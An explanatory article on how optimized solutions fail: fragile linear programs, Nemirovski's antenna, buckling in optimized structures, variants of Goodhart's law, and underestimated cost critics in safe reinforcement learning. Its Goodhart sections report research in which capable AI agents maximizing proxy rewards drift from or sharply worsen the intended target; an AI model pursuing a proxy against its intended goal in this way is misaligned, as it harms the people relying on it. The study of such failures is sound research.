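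It is also unclear how typical the NETLIB problems are. In *Computational Experience and the Explanatory Value of Condition Measures for Linear Optimization*, Ordóñez and Freund (2003) found that 71% of them are *ill-posed*, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the data can leave the problem, or the companion problem that solvers use to prove optimality, without a feasible solution. After CPLEX simplified the problems, as solvers routinely do before they start, only 19% were ill-posed, so much of the fragility they measured came from how people had written the problems. Their measure also allows errors in coefficients that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski treated as exact, so the 71% and the 13 in 90 describe different kinds of failure.

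Leaving no slack in the constraints improved the fragile solutions very little. Ben-Tal and colleagues report that on every NETLIB problem, solutions that could withstand errors of 0.1% were less than 1% worse than the fragile ones.

### An antenna that works only on paper

Errors can also arise when people carry out a solution. If a setting x is 0.1% too high, the term ax is 0.1% too high, just as if the coefficient a were 0.1% too high. In constraint 372, these errors would also affect x₈₈₀, and the worst violation would double to about 900%.

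Nemirovski gives the example of a flat, round antenna with a radius of 1 metre, made of a central circle and nine rings of equal area. It transmits at a wavelength of 50 centimetres. Each of the ten elements has a *diagram*, which assigns a number to every direction. The designer chooses a weight for each element, and the antenna's diagram is the weighted sum of the ten diagrams. The energy sent in a direction is proportional to the square of the antenna's diagram in that direction.

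The goal is a beam within 15 degrees of vertical. The target diagram is zero outside this cone and rises to 1 at vertical. A linear program finds the weights that minimize the largest gap between the antenna's diagram and the target over 240 angles. In theory, that gap is 0.059, and 85% of the energy goes into the cone.

Nemirovski then gave each weight an independent random error and repeated this 100 times at each of three error levels:

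| Largest error in a weight | Mean gap | Range of gaps | Mean share of energy in the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.059 | | 85.1% |
| 0.01% | 5.7 | 1.3 to 14.0 | 16.4% |
| 0.1% | 57 | 11 to 177 | 16.5% |
| 1% | 507 | 39 to 1,484 | 14.9% |

With errors of at most 0.01%, the average gap was almost a hundred times the planned gap. An antenna that transmitted equally in all upward directions would send 3.4% of its energy into the cone, because the cone covers 3.4% of the sky. In a tenth of the trials at 0.01%, the optimized antenna sent 2.2% or less. The mean share of energy in the cone hardly changes at higher error levels because the errors already dominate the diagram at 0.01%, and larger errors mainly scale it up.

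This can happen only if the weights are enormous. By Nemirovski's formula, each element's diagram is about 0.16 straight up and no larger in any other direction. To reach a total near 1 straight up, the ten weights must add up to about 6. But errors of 0.01% can move the diagram by 14 only if the absolute values of the weights add up to more than half a million. The solution must therefore have huge positive and negative weights that almost cancel. The weights would have to be accurate to about one part in a million to keep the average effect of the errors within the planned gap.

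The large terms in PILOT4 may reflect the scale of its operations. The antenna's large terms come from the optimization, since the same ten elements also allow a stable design with a planned gap of 0.082, according to the lecture slides *Linear Optimization Problem, its Data and Structure*. The nominal design improves on that figure only if its weights are almost perfect. Errors in those weights can't reduce the gap, because the weights are already the best possible for the true physics, whereas errors in constraint 372 help half the time.

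This kind of fragility can occur without active constraints. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a second antenna, with 40 rings, in two ways. One design had to keep the diagram between 0.9 and 1 within 13 degrees of vertical while minimizing the largest stray signal at altitudes up to 70 degrees. The planned stray signal was 0.018, but errors of up to 0.1% raised it to between 97 and 536.

The other version had no constraints and minimized the root-mean-square distance from an ideal diagram. The planned distance was 0.014, but with the same level of error it ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Some weights were so large that a 0.1% error in them moved the solution well away from the optimum. A tiny step would have barely changed the distance, because the objective is flat at an unconstrained optimum.

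### When errors move together

In all these trials, each coefficient or weight was assumed to have its own independent error, which is pessimistic for the antenna. If a fault in the common power supply made all ten weights 0.01% too high, the whole diagram would be 1.0001 times the planned one, and the beam would keep its shape.

Assuming independent errors is optimistic for constraint 372. All seven uncertain terms are negative, so a shared error shifts them all in the same direction. If the seven coefficients share one error, uniformly distributed between −0.1% and 0.1%, the probability of a violation above 150% rises from 0.18 to 0.33, and the average violation, when one occurs, rises from 125% to 224%.

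### Structures with nothing to spare

An optimized structure can also be fragile because it has only the material that the planned load requires. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a cantilever arm from thin bars with a fixed total weight, and made it as rigid as possible against one load. They measured *compliance*, which is lower for a more rigid arm. A stray load 1% as large as the intended one produced 17 times the compliance. Since compliance grows with the square of the load, the arm was about 170,000 times as flexible against the stray load. The optimizer leaves out any bar that doesn't help carry the intended load, because the bar would use up weight without improving the objective. The optimal plan for the two-product plant left out cooling time for the same reason.

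In 1974, the engineers Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt warned of a related danger in structures that can buckle. A thin-walled column under compression can bow along its whole length (overall buckling) or wrinkle in its walls (local buckling). Each pattern is a *buckling mode*, with a critical load at which a perfect column would start to buckle that way.

If a square tube is made from a fixed amount of material, widening it makes its walls thinner. In the standard elastic formulas, the critical load for overall buckling is proportional to the square of the width, while the critical load for local buckling is inversely proportional to the fourth power. A tube without imperfections can carry only the smaller of the two loads, so the best width is the one that makes them equal. Both buckling constraints are therefore active at the optimum. Widening the tube by 10% from there raises the overall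 buckling load by 21% but lowers the local one by 32%. Narrowing it by 10% lowers the overall buckling load by 19%. Lillico, Butler and colleagues say in *Optimum Design and Testing of a Post-Buckled Stiffened Panel* that the usual way of optimizing aerospace structures typically makes the two loads almost equal.

Making the local and overall critical loads coincide does harm because a real column is never perfectly straight. As the load increases, a slight bow grows and puts extra compression on the inside of the curve. The walls there are already close to their local critical load, so they wrinkle and lose stiffness. The column then bends more easily, which compresses the inner walls further. If the local critical load were much higher than the overall one, the walls would still be far from wrinkling when the column began to bow.

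Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, describe the result for two classic examples. When the critical loads are well separated, the structure remains stable after it starts to buckle. When they come close together, its behaviour after buckling becomes highly unstable. For small imperfections, structures of this unstable kind typically follow a law discovered by the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter:

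greatest load = critical load × (1 − S × imperfection^(2/3))

where S measures the structure's sensitivity. Because of the power 2/3, small imperfections matter disproportionately. Making a column eight times as straight still leaves a quarter of the loss. And in a symmetrical column, a bow in either direction lowers the greatest load, so the losses don't average out.

Kouhia and colleagues apply the law to a simple column in which buckling coincides with yielding of the material. For a column 20 times as long as it is wide, the simplest version of their model implies that an initial tilt of 0.1 millimetres per metre reduces the strength by about 5%, and a tilt of 1 millimetre per metre reduces it by about 20%.

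Despite these losses, the "naive" optimized design, in which the modes coincide, may still be the best one available, as Byskov (2004) notes in *Mode Interaction in Structures*. If interaction between the modes reduced the square tube's strength by 20%, it would still carry 80% of its nominal load. A tube 10% narrower could carry at most 81% of that load, and one 10% wider at most 68%. The main danger would be an engineer relying on the full nominal load.

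Byskov also says that early studies of truss columns, including Thompson and Hunt's, overestimated the effect because they ignored the continuity of the flanges. In another much-studied model column, imperfections can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on the ratio of the local to the overall critical load.

### Tests on real structures

Butler, Lillico, Hunt and colleagues (2001), in *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, tested the effect on five aluminium panels with stiffening ribs. They had designed the panels with optimization software based on linear buckling theory, and compressed them past the first buckling until they collapsed. In all five, the final failure showed significant interaction between buckling modes. The researchers highlight a violently unstable and unpredictable failure in which overall buckling combined with buckling of the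 ribs. It could occur even when the first buckling of the skin pushed the panel the opposite way. The tests support the proposed mechanism, but evidence of interaction doesn't by itself show how much strength the panels lost.

An optimizer that considers only one failure mode can produce a structure that is vulnerable to another. *Extremal Structures with Embedded Pre-Failure Indicators* (2024) describes a printed structure optimized solely to resist global buckling. Residual stresses from printing buckled it locally before it was loaded. A second design added a requirement to prevent local buckling.

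Lillico and colleagues had better results with a panel designed to avoid coinciding modes. They planned for the skin between the ribs to buckle at 60% of the design load of 69 kilonewtons, and allowed for an initial bow of 1/500 of the length, about 1.1 millimetres. A detailed simulation of the test conditions predicted failure at 70.8 kilonewtons for a straight panel, 65.4 with a bow in one direction and 78.8 with a bow in the other. The ribs are on only one side of the skin, so the direction of the bow determines whether it adds compression to the skin or to the ribs. Four test panels failed much as predicted, which the researchers took as evidence that their software could produce a satisfactory preliminary design.

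## Extremal Goodhart: when a proxy fails outside its usual range

An estimate of a bridge's capacity or a furnace's temperature concerns the quantity people want to know, but often they can't measure that quantity and measure something related instead. A school that wants its pupils to learn looks at test scores, and a university that wants good research counts citations. The *proxy* is the quantity someone measures and optimizes, and the *target* is the quantity they want. A proxy can match the target in almost every ordinary case and still fail when an optimizer pushes it to an extreme.

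### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a paper on British monetary policy, that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the idea in the later wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (By "target" she means the thing people aim at, which is the proxy in the sense above.)

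*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail when people optimize it. In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing the option with the highest proxy value also selects for noise in the proxy, as in the optimizer's curse. In *extremal* Goodhart, the chosen option lies in a range where the proxy and the target are related differently than in the range people observed. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy without affecting the target, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when other people exploit the proxy for their own aims. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

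Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, say that these problems tend to appear in a set order as optimization increases: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. Someone who has corrected for noise may therefore have solved only the first.

### Missing terms and changes of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal variant into two subtypes. In *model insufficiency*, the proxy is a simplification that is accurate only near the observations. Their formula amounts to a straight line through an observed state sᵢ:

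M(s) = G(sᵢ) + G′(sᵢ) · (s − sᵢ)

where M is the proxy, G is the target and G′ is the target's slope. Suppose the target is s − s³/30 and all the observations lie between −1 and 1. The line M = s is never off by more than 0.033 in that range. At s = 3, the line gives 3 and the target is 2.1. At s = 6, the line gives 6 and the target is −1.2. The straight line for the furnace temperature failed in the same way, because the term it left out was small on ordinary days.

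Enough data from the ordinary range could in principle reveal the cubic term. But Manheim and Garrabrant note that a relation's exact form is harder to detect from a limited range, and that people usually study a complex system before anyone has optimized it.

In a *change of regime*, people may have learned the relation correctly for the observed range, but a different relation applies outside it:

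G = M + x if M ≤ a
G = M + y if M > a

One example is the relation between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Measurements from within that layer, however many, don't show how wind speed varies with height above it.

If x and y are constants, an optimizer can recover from the change. For example, if a = 3, x = 0 and y = −2, the target drops from 3 to 1 as the proxy passes 3, then rises again and returns to 3 when the proxy reaches 5. A change that makes the target fall as the proxy rises is worse, because further optimization only adds to the loss.

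### A proxy without noise

Suppose the proxy M follows a standard normal distribution across the available options. The target equals M up to 3, then falls by 2 for each further unit:

G = M if M ≤ 3
G = 9 − 2M if M > 3

The proxy and target agree exactly for 99.87% of random options, and their overall correlation is 0.999. Someone who checked 100 random options would have an 87% chance of finding no disagreement at all. Now let an optimizer search through some number of random options and choose the one with the highest proxy:

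| Options searched | Average proxy of the chosen option | Average target of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | −0.7 |

Searching a million options instead of a thousand raises the proxy by 1.6 but makes the target negative, so anyone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

Shrinkage for noise can't help, because the noise variance is zero and the formula leaves every estimate unchanged. Measuring the chosen option again would give the same proxy value.

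Demski and Garrabrant relate regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A Bayesian estimate handles noise within the observed range well if the prior is right. In their example, the target has a variance of 1, and the proxy is the target plus or minus 10 with equal probability. An option with a proxy of 10.3 almost certainly has a target of 0.3, and one with a proxy of −8.5 almost certainly has a target of 1.5, so a Bayesian picks the second option despite its much lower proxy.

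They say a Bayesian solution also works for extremal Goodhart in principle, if the prior gives enough weight to the possible failures. But they doubt that anyone can trust a prior to foresee problems with proposals that an optimizer has tuned to look good under that same prior.

The threshold example shows how much weight would be enough. Suppose an analyst gives probability p to the break at 3 and otherwise expects the target to go on matching the proxy. For an option with M above 3, the expected target is

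(1 − p)M + p(9 − 2M) = M − 3p(M − 3)

This increases with M when p is below one third, so an analyst who gives the break a 10% chance will still choose the option with the highest proxy. With a million options, the analyst will expect a target of about 4.3 but get −0.7 if the break is real. Data from below 3 fit both hypotheses equally well, so they cannot change p.

### When the discrepancy is random

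In that example, the proxy determined the target exactly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a proxy that differs from the target by a random amount:

M = G + ξ

where ξ is the *discrepancy*. In most of their results, ξ is independent of G. They ask what happens as an optimizer keeps only a smaller and smaller top fraction of options by proxy. The answer depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, meaning how quickly large values become rare.

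If the target and the noise ξ are both normal, the shrinkage formula gives the average target among options with a given proxy value. With equal variances, this average rises half as fast as the proxy, however high the proxy goes. The correlation between proxy and target fades slowly among the options with the highest proxy values. If it is 0.9 overall, it is about 0.54 among the top 1% and 0.36 among the top millionth. The proxy is therefore poor at ranking options within these groups, but selecting them is still worthwhile, because their average targets are 2.4 and 4.5 standard deviations above the overall mean.

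Next, suppose the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the discrepancy has an exponential distribution with mean 0.1. Selection raises the average target from 0.5 to 0.9, and it stays there no matter how strict the selection becomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the term *weak* Goodhart's law for cases like this, where further optimization is useless but harmless.

In the *strong* version, the proxy and target are negatively correlated among the top options. This can happen if the discrepancy follows a *power law*, which makes large values much more likely. If the target is the same as before and the discrepancy exceeds x with probability (0.01/x)^2.5 for any x above 0.01, the overall correlation between proxy and target is again 0.999.

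| Proxy at least | Share of options | Average target |
|---|---|---|
| (no selection) | all | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 1.7% | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 4,900 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 in 230,000 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1 in 28 million | 0.52 |

An option with a target of 1 needs a discrepancy of 1 to reach a proxy of 2, while an option with a target of 0 needs a discrepancy of 2. Under this power law, the better option is 5.7 times (2^2.5) as likely to qualify. To reach a proxy of 10, the two options need discrepancies of 9 and 10, and the better one is only 1.3 times as likely to qualify. The better option's advantage keeps shrinking as the threshold rises, so the average target falls back toward 0.5.

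El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the overall correlation between proxy and target is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99, this fraction is 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough, since it gives about 5% for the power-law example, where the average target value keeps improving until only about the top 1.4% remain.

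If the target has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, the proxy gets better under selection. When both also follow power laws, the correlation between proxy and target among the top options approaches 1. Later work calls such cases *benign*.

### Why the tails matter

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, explains the difference by how an extreme total is most likely to arise. Suppose the target and discrepancy are both standard normal and add up to 10. A split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a split of 10 and 0, because a value of 10 is so rare under a normal distribution. Selecting for a high total therefore yields some of both target and discrepancy. If both instead have a density proportional to e^(−√|x|), the split of 10 and 0 is almost four times as likely as the even split. An extreme total then usually comes almost entirely from one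 source, which is the discrepancy if it has the heavier tail.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for independent errors. If the error is heavy-tailed and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average target falls back to what it would be without selection as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thinner than that of any exponential distribution and the target has no upper limit, the average target grows without limit.

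The first theorem also applies to a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang couldn't analyse, in which the target is evenly spread and the discrepancy is *log-normal* (its logarithm is normal). In their computation, the average target rose, fell, and then rose again to a higher level than before as selection became stricter, though they warned that the computation might be unreliable. The second rise may be real, but a log-normal discrepancy satisfies the theorem's conditions, so the average must return to 0.5 when selection is strict enough.

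A reader of the 2023 post objected to the word "catastrophic" for an outcome that is no worse than not optimizing. If the discrepancy is independent of the target, selecting on the proxy can't do worse on average than picking at random. An option with a higher target value needs a smaller discrepancy to pass any threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass. In the power-law example, going from the top 1.7% to the top 28-millionth loses almost everything selection gained, but the result is still slightly better than a random pick. One of the post's writers replied that a random outcome can itself be very bad, depending on the options.

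### When the discrepancy depends on the target

When the discrepancy is not independent of the target, selecting on the proxy can do much worse than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average target falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. At every value of the target, the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance, so checking the proxy's bias and typical error would not reveal the problem. But the discrepancy has a heavier tail where the target is worse, so the highest proxy values come mainly from the worst options.

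Making a proxy more accurate can also make it fail at extreme values. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the target is standard normal and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. If the two are independent, options with a proxy of m have an average target of m/5, which grows without limit as m increases. Suppose the error is then removed from every option whose target lies outside the range from −1 to 1. An option outside that range can reach a proxy of 10 only if its target is 10, which almost never happens. An option with a target of 1 can reach it with an error of 9, which is rare but far more likely. So nearly all the options with extreme proxies have targets between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues say that the average target approaches 0. It should approach 1, because options at the top of the range need the smallest errors, but their main point that the target stops improving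 still holds.

A May 2025 follow-up to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's paper drops the assumption that the target and the discrepancy are independent. It finds that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. For a light-tailed target with a heavy-tailed discrepancy, it gives an example in which over-optimization occurs at a rate inversely proportional to the heaviness of the discrepancy's tail.

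According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025), the follow-up studies the correlation between proxy and target among the top options. Its first finding can therefore be consistent with the example from Kwa and colleagues, where all the tails are light and dependence makes a large difference. In that example, the correlation fades to zero with or without the dependence, but the average target grows without limit in one case and stops at 1 in the other. A fading correlation alone doesn't show whether optimization still helps.

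El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user. After each recommendation, the user says whether the next one should be higher or lower on some scale, and the algorithm adjusts. The user's stated preference drifts toward what they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 random settings of the algorithm's step size, the correlation between proxy and target was 0.8. The highest target score was 56,539, but the setting with the highest proxy had a target score of only 986.

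They don't regard this as compelling evidence about real systems. The scoring formula also favors extreme results, because a single recommendation that almost exactly matches the user's preference can score up to 100,000 points.

### Where the two variants overlap

The power-law example is regressional under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, because the proxy is the target plus independent noise. But it closely resembles the threshold example, since in both the overall correlation is 0.999, and moderate selection works well while strong selection undoes the gain.

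This is because the outcome depends on the tail of the noise distribution, which ordinary data hardly contain. Among 1,000 random options, about three have a discrepancy above 0.1. Even an option with the maximum target of 1 needs a discrepancy of 1 to reach a proxy of 2, and only one option in 100,000 has a discrepancy above that. An analyst who estimates the noise from ordinary options has to extrapolate the tail, and the usual shrinkage formula does this badly because it assumes normal errors. For a proxy of 2, it would estimate a target of about 1.98, although no target can exceed 1.

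Two practical differences remain. An analyst who knew the true tail of the noise could correct for it, inferring a target of about 0.5 from a proxy of 10 and preferring an option with a proxy near 1. Also, if the discrepancy is a measurement error, measuring the winning option again independently will probably expose it. In the threshold example, measuring the proxy again would not reveal the problem, so someone has to measure the target itself.

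### Limits as breaking points

The relation between a proxy and a target can also change because an optimizer has reached a limit. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. The target is x + y, but only x is easy to measure, so the proxy is x. Resources are limited:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

Suppose the optimizer starts at (3, 3), where the target is 6, and raises only x. The proxy and target rise together until x is 3.58 and the target is 6.58. The resource constraint then becomes active, and raising x further requires lowering y. At first, y falls by 1.5 units per unit of x, and by the end it falls by 19. The proxy is highest at about (4.25, 0), where the target is only 4.25. The example has no noise and the formulas stay the same, but x and the target stop rising together once the constraint is active.

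Neth takes the model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved in 2020 that maximizing such a proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible value, if every feature uses some of the limited resources. The two-product plant lost its cooling time in the same way.

The same reasoning applies to constraints. A constraint model fitted to ordinary operation is a proxy for the true constraint, but the optimizer relies on it at the limit, and people often set limits where a system starts to behave differently. For example, steel springs back from a small load but stays bent after a large one, so a straight line fitted at small loads may become inaccurate near the limit.

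Suppose the furnace is at 800 degrees with a load of 2.5 tonnes and must not exceed 860. Each extra tonne adds 40 degrees up to a load of 3.8 tonnes. Above that, cracks in the lining open and each extra tonne adds 200. If daily loads are normally distributed with a mean of 2.5 tonnes and a standard deviation of 0.5, the load exceeds 3.8 tonnes on only about one day in 200. A model based on the other days puts the limit at 4 tonnes, where the real temperature is 892 degrees. The real limit is 3.84 tonnes.

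In the threshold example, the optimizer had to search hundreds of random options to have an even chance of passing 3. But the furnace owner can set the load directly. If the modelled furnace limit is active, the first optimized plan already calls for 4 tonnes.

The measuring instrument can also become inaccurate at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low when the wind exceeds what they were built for. If a port stops its cranes at a reading of 25 metres per second and the gauge starts to read too low at 20, the cranes may still be running in a wind of 30.

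A change of regime can also make the model too strict, for example if a second fan switches on at 3.8 tonnes. Engineers often set a limit well below the point where behaviour changes, so that the ordinary relation still holds at the limit.

### When the relation holds

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers the objection that a proxy can remain useful however hard someone optimizes it. If the proxy and target have a joint normal distribution, the target rises linearly with the proxy, so the proxy is inefficient, but "it's not doomed". The post accepts this calculation but replies that errors in practice may have heavier tails.

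A reviewer of the post thought even this reply missed the main problem. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dolls than people. That failure doesn't behave like independent noise, whether light-tailed or heavy-tailed. One of the writers agreed that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall, and said they had set out to model regressional Goodhart.

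Leaving something out of the proxy doesn't always cause failure either. In another of Neth's examples, the target is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5. At the limit, each added unit of y displaces one unit of x but contributes twice as much to the target, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes the target. Even in the example with happiness and beauty, an optimizer that starts at (2, 2) raises the target slightly, from 4 to 4.25. The result depends on how much each gain in the proxy takes away from the target and on how far the optimizer can go.

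*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents. It proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless people specify that reward in astronomical detail. But it also proves that even a reward with little detail can produce better results than the status quo if people limit the agent's capabilities enough.

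Maier and colleagues argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down human preferences exactly enough to work out the tail of the discrepancy or locate the breaking point in advance. They conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimize such systems. The uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but an unknown tail isn't necessarily a heavy one. Their stronger argument is that a proxy for something as complex as human preferences leaves many things out, and the discrepancy can grow along any of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more reserved and says that these mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful or mean that stronger optimization always hurts the target.

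That paper recommends testing a proxy under the same selection it will be used for. In the threshold example, someone measuring the target for random options would need about 740 measurements, on average, to find one beyond the break. Measuring it for the option with the highest proxy score out of 10,000 would almost certainly reveal the problem the first time. This works only if someone can measure the target and the tested option can fail without serious harm.

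## Learned safety costs and learned rewards in AI training

The furnace owner fitted a model and then optimized, whereas *reinforcement learning* does both together. An *agent*, which may be a robot or a program, tries actions, learns to estimate where they lead, and gradually improves its *policy*, the rule that selects its actions. The policy relies on these estimates and also determines which new data the agent collects. Researchers have measured errors in such estimates for agents that must keep some harm below a limit, and for language models trained to give answers that people prefer.

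### A budget for harm

In safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward r and a cost c at every step. A robot might earn reward for moving toward a goal and incur a cost of 1 whenever it touches an obstacle. The problem is then:

maximize E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]
subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here d is the safety budget, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The true constraint h is the expected total cost minus d.

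The agent doesn't know the expected cost of an action, so it trains a neural network, the *cost critic*, to estimate it. The estimate Q̂_c(s, a) is the total future cost of taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on. A second network estimates the future reward, Q̂_r(s, a). The policy favours actions with a high value of

Q̂_r(s, a) − λ · Q̂_c(s, a)

The multiplier λ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost, like the furnace's shadow price. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so the algorithm raises λ while the cost is above the budget and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is below. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ.

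### Why the cost estimate comes out low

The optimizer's curse also applies to a quantity that the optimizer is meant to keep small. If three equally rewarding actions each have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest estimate averages 8.3.

The error can then spread to other estimates. Most algorithms don't wait for the end of an episode to correct the critic. They train it toward the target

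c + γ · Q̂_c(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the policy picks there. If the critic underestimates the cost of a′, the target is too low, and the estimate for the earlier action becomes too low as well. Suppose the choice of action adds an underestimate of 0.1 at every step, and γ is 0.99. The total underestimate B then satisfies B = 0.99 · (B + 0.1), which gives B = 9.9. New experience works against this, because an agent that takes an underestimated action incurs the real cost and the critic can learn from it. But the agent has to cause the harm first.

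Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that errors in the cost do more harm in training than errors in the reward. If every reward estimate is 5 too high, the ranking of the actions stays the same, but if every cost estimate is 5 too low, the agent can exceed its budget by 5. Errors in the cost can also move the penalty weight λ in the wrong direction. If the budget is 25, the true cost is 27 and the estimate is 24, an algorithm that relies on the estimate lowers λ when it should raise it.

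### Measuring the underestimate

Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, an *off-policy* algorithm, meaning it reuses data from earlier versions of the policy. Such algorithms need fewer new trials, but their critics must evaluate actions that are rare in the stored data. During training, the researchers ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average actual cost with the critic's estimate. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy did poorly at staying within its budget.

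Their correction uses four or six cost critics, trained on the same data from different starting weights. The policy and the multiplier use

mean of the estimates + k × their standard deviation

with k usually set to 0.5. The critics tend to disagree most where data are scarce, so the margin is largest there. With k set to 0, the agents broke the constraint significantly more often, and on two navigation tasks they never arrived at a policy that satisfied it. Setting k too high reduced the reward.

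Another penalty keeps the policy stable near the limit, so the agent gathers data there and the critics' estimates come to agree. In the two example tasks, the cautious estimate gradually approached the true cost.

In simulated navigation and running tasks, the full method earned as much reward as the best on-policy methods (which use only data from the current policy) with far fewer trials. It also updated its networks up to 40 times per step, more than the off-policy methods it was compared with. When Wu and colleagues gave those off-policy methods more updates, they earned more reward but did not stay within their budgets any better.

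The researchers also tested the policy on a real advertising platform, with 204.8 million bids for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The policy had to maximize advertisers' payments while keeping each one's return on investment above a target. In the last two weeks, its violation rates were 18.2% and 17.3%, while those of four other methods ranged from 19.5% to 23.1%. It also brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method. The constraint was still far from satisfied, although some violations may be unavoidable because each advertiser starts below the target and reaches it only as sales come in.

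### Remembering dangerous situations

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found the same bias in two on-policy methods: PID Lagrangian, which uses a multiplier, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which enforces the limit within each small policy update. Across several tasks, both methods consistently underestimated the true cost, which the researchers measured by averaging over 1,000 episodes. Because both methods are on-policy, reusing old data can't be the only cause of the bias.

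Their method stores situations in which the agent incurred a cost. When the agent enters a new situation, the method finds the ten nearest stored ones and adds an extra cost to the critic's target. The closer the stored situations are, the higher the extra cost. The method then compares the critic's estimates with the costs of recent episodes. It increases the weight of the extra cost if the estimates were too low and reduces it if they were too high.

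They tested this on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, using six random seeds for each method. The bias approached zero, and the agents broke the limit much less often than agents trained with the original methods, while earning similar or better reward. In the four running tasks, where the cost depended on speed, the agents stayed within the limit throughout training.

Replacing the extra cost with a constant didn't work as well. The reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A uniform increase doesn't help the critic distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones.

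They also tried taking the higher of two critics' estimates, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. They attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the two critics. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four estimates as a heuristic to make underestimates less likely.

Gao and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the true cost, but only for a finite problem in which the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often. The proof also requires the extra cost to fade over time. The memory is empty until the agent has done something unsafe. For uses such as driving, where unsafe experience is expensive, they suggest filling the memory from existing records.

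### When costs are rare

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) train critics to predict the whole distribution of future cost instead of only its average. Each critic outputs quantiles, which the method pools across critics. It then discards the lowest ones, which raises the cost estimate. In navigation tasks, where costs are rare, discarding too many quantiles can slow learning, so the method keeps them all and bases its cautious estimate on the high-cost end of the distribution.

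On five navigation tasks with ten runs each, the critics underestimated the cost early in training, and the agents exceeded their limit of 10. Later the bias approached zero and the costs fell below the limit. Changing how the agents explored made little difference. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, underestimation is the main reason agents exceed the limit. The timing fits this explanation, but an agent at the start of training would probably hit obstacles even with a perfect critic.

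They also trained simulated cars and tested each policy on 2,000 drives per scenario. SACLag uses a multiplier, and ORAC combines the same kind of quantile critics with a different way of exploring. The table gives the number of collisions:

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACLag | 194 | 33 | 55 |
| Wu and colleagues | 186 | 23 | 36 |
| ORAC | 97 | 18 | 28 |
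| Li and colleagues | 99 | 12 | 21 |

Both methods with quantile critics had fewer collisions than the other two, but ORAC's cars ran out of time on 887 of the overtaking drives. The new method had no timeouts in that scenario. Training took so long that the researchers trained each method only once, so a difference like 12 against 18 may be luck.

The simulator also affects these numbers. Its other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling, which the researchers blame for the many collisions in overtaking. All the safety-budget experiments described here, except the advertising test, took place in simulators, which measure every cost without error.

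### Overshooting with an accurate estimate

An agent can exceed its cost limit even if its cost estimates are accurate, because the penalty weight λ adjusts gradually. When the cost first passes the limit, λ is still low, so the policy keeps moving toward higher cost. λ may then rise so far that the policy gives up more reward than necessary. The cost then swings back and forth across the limit.

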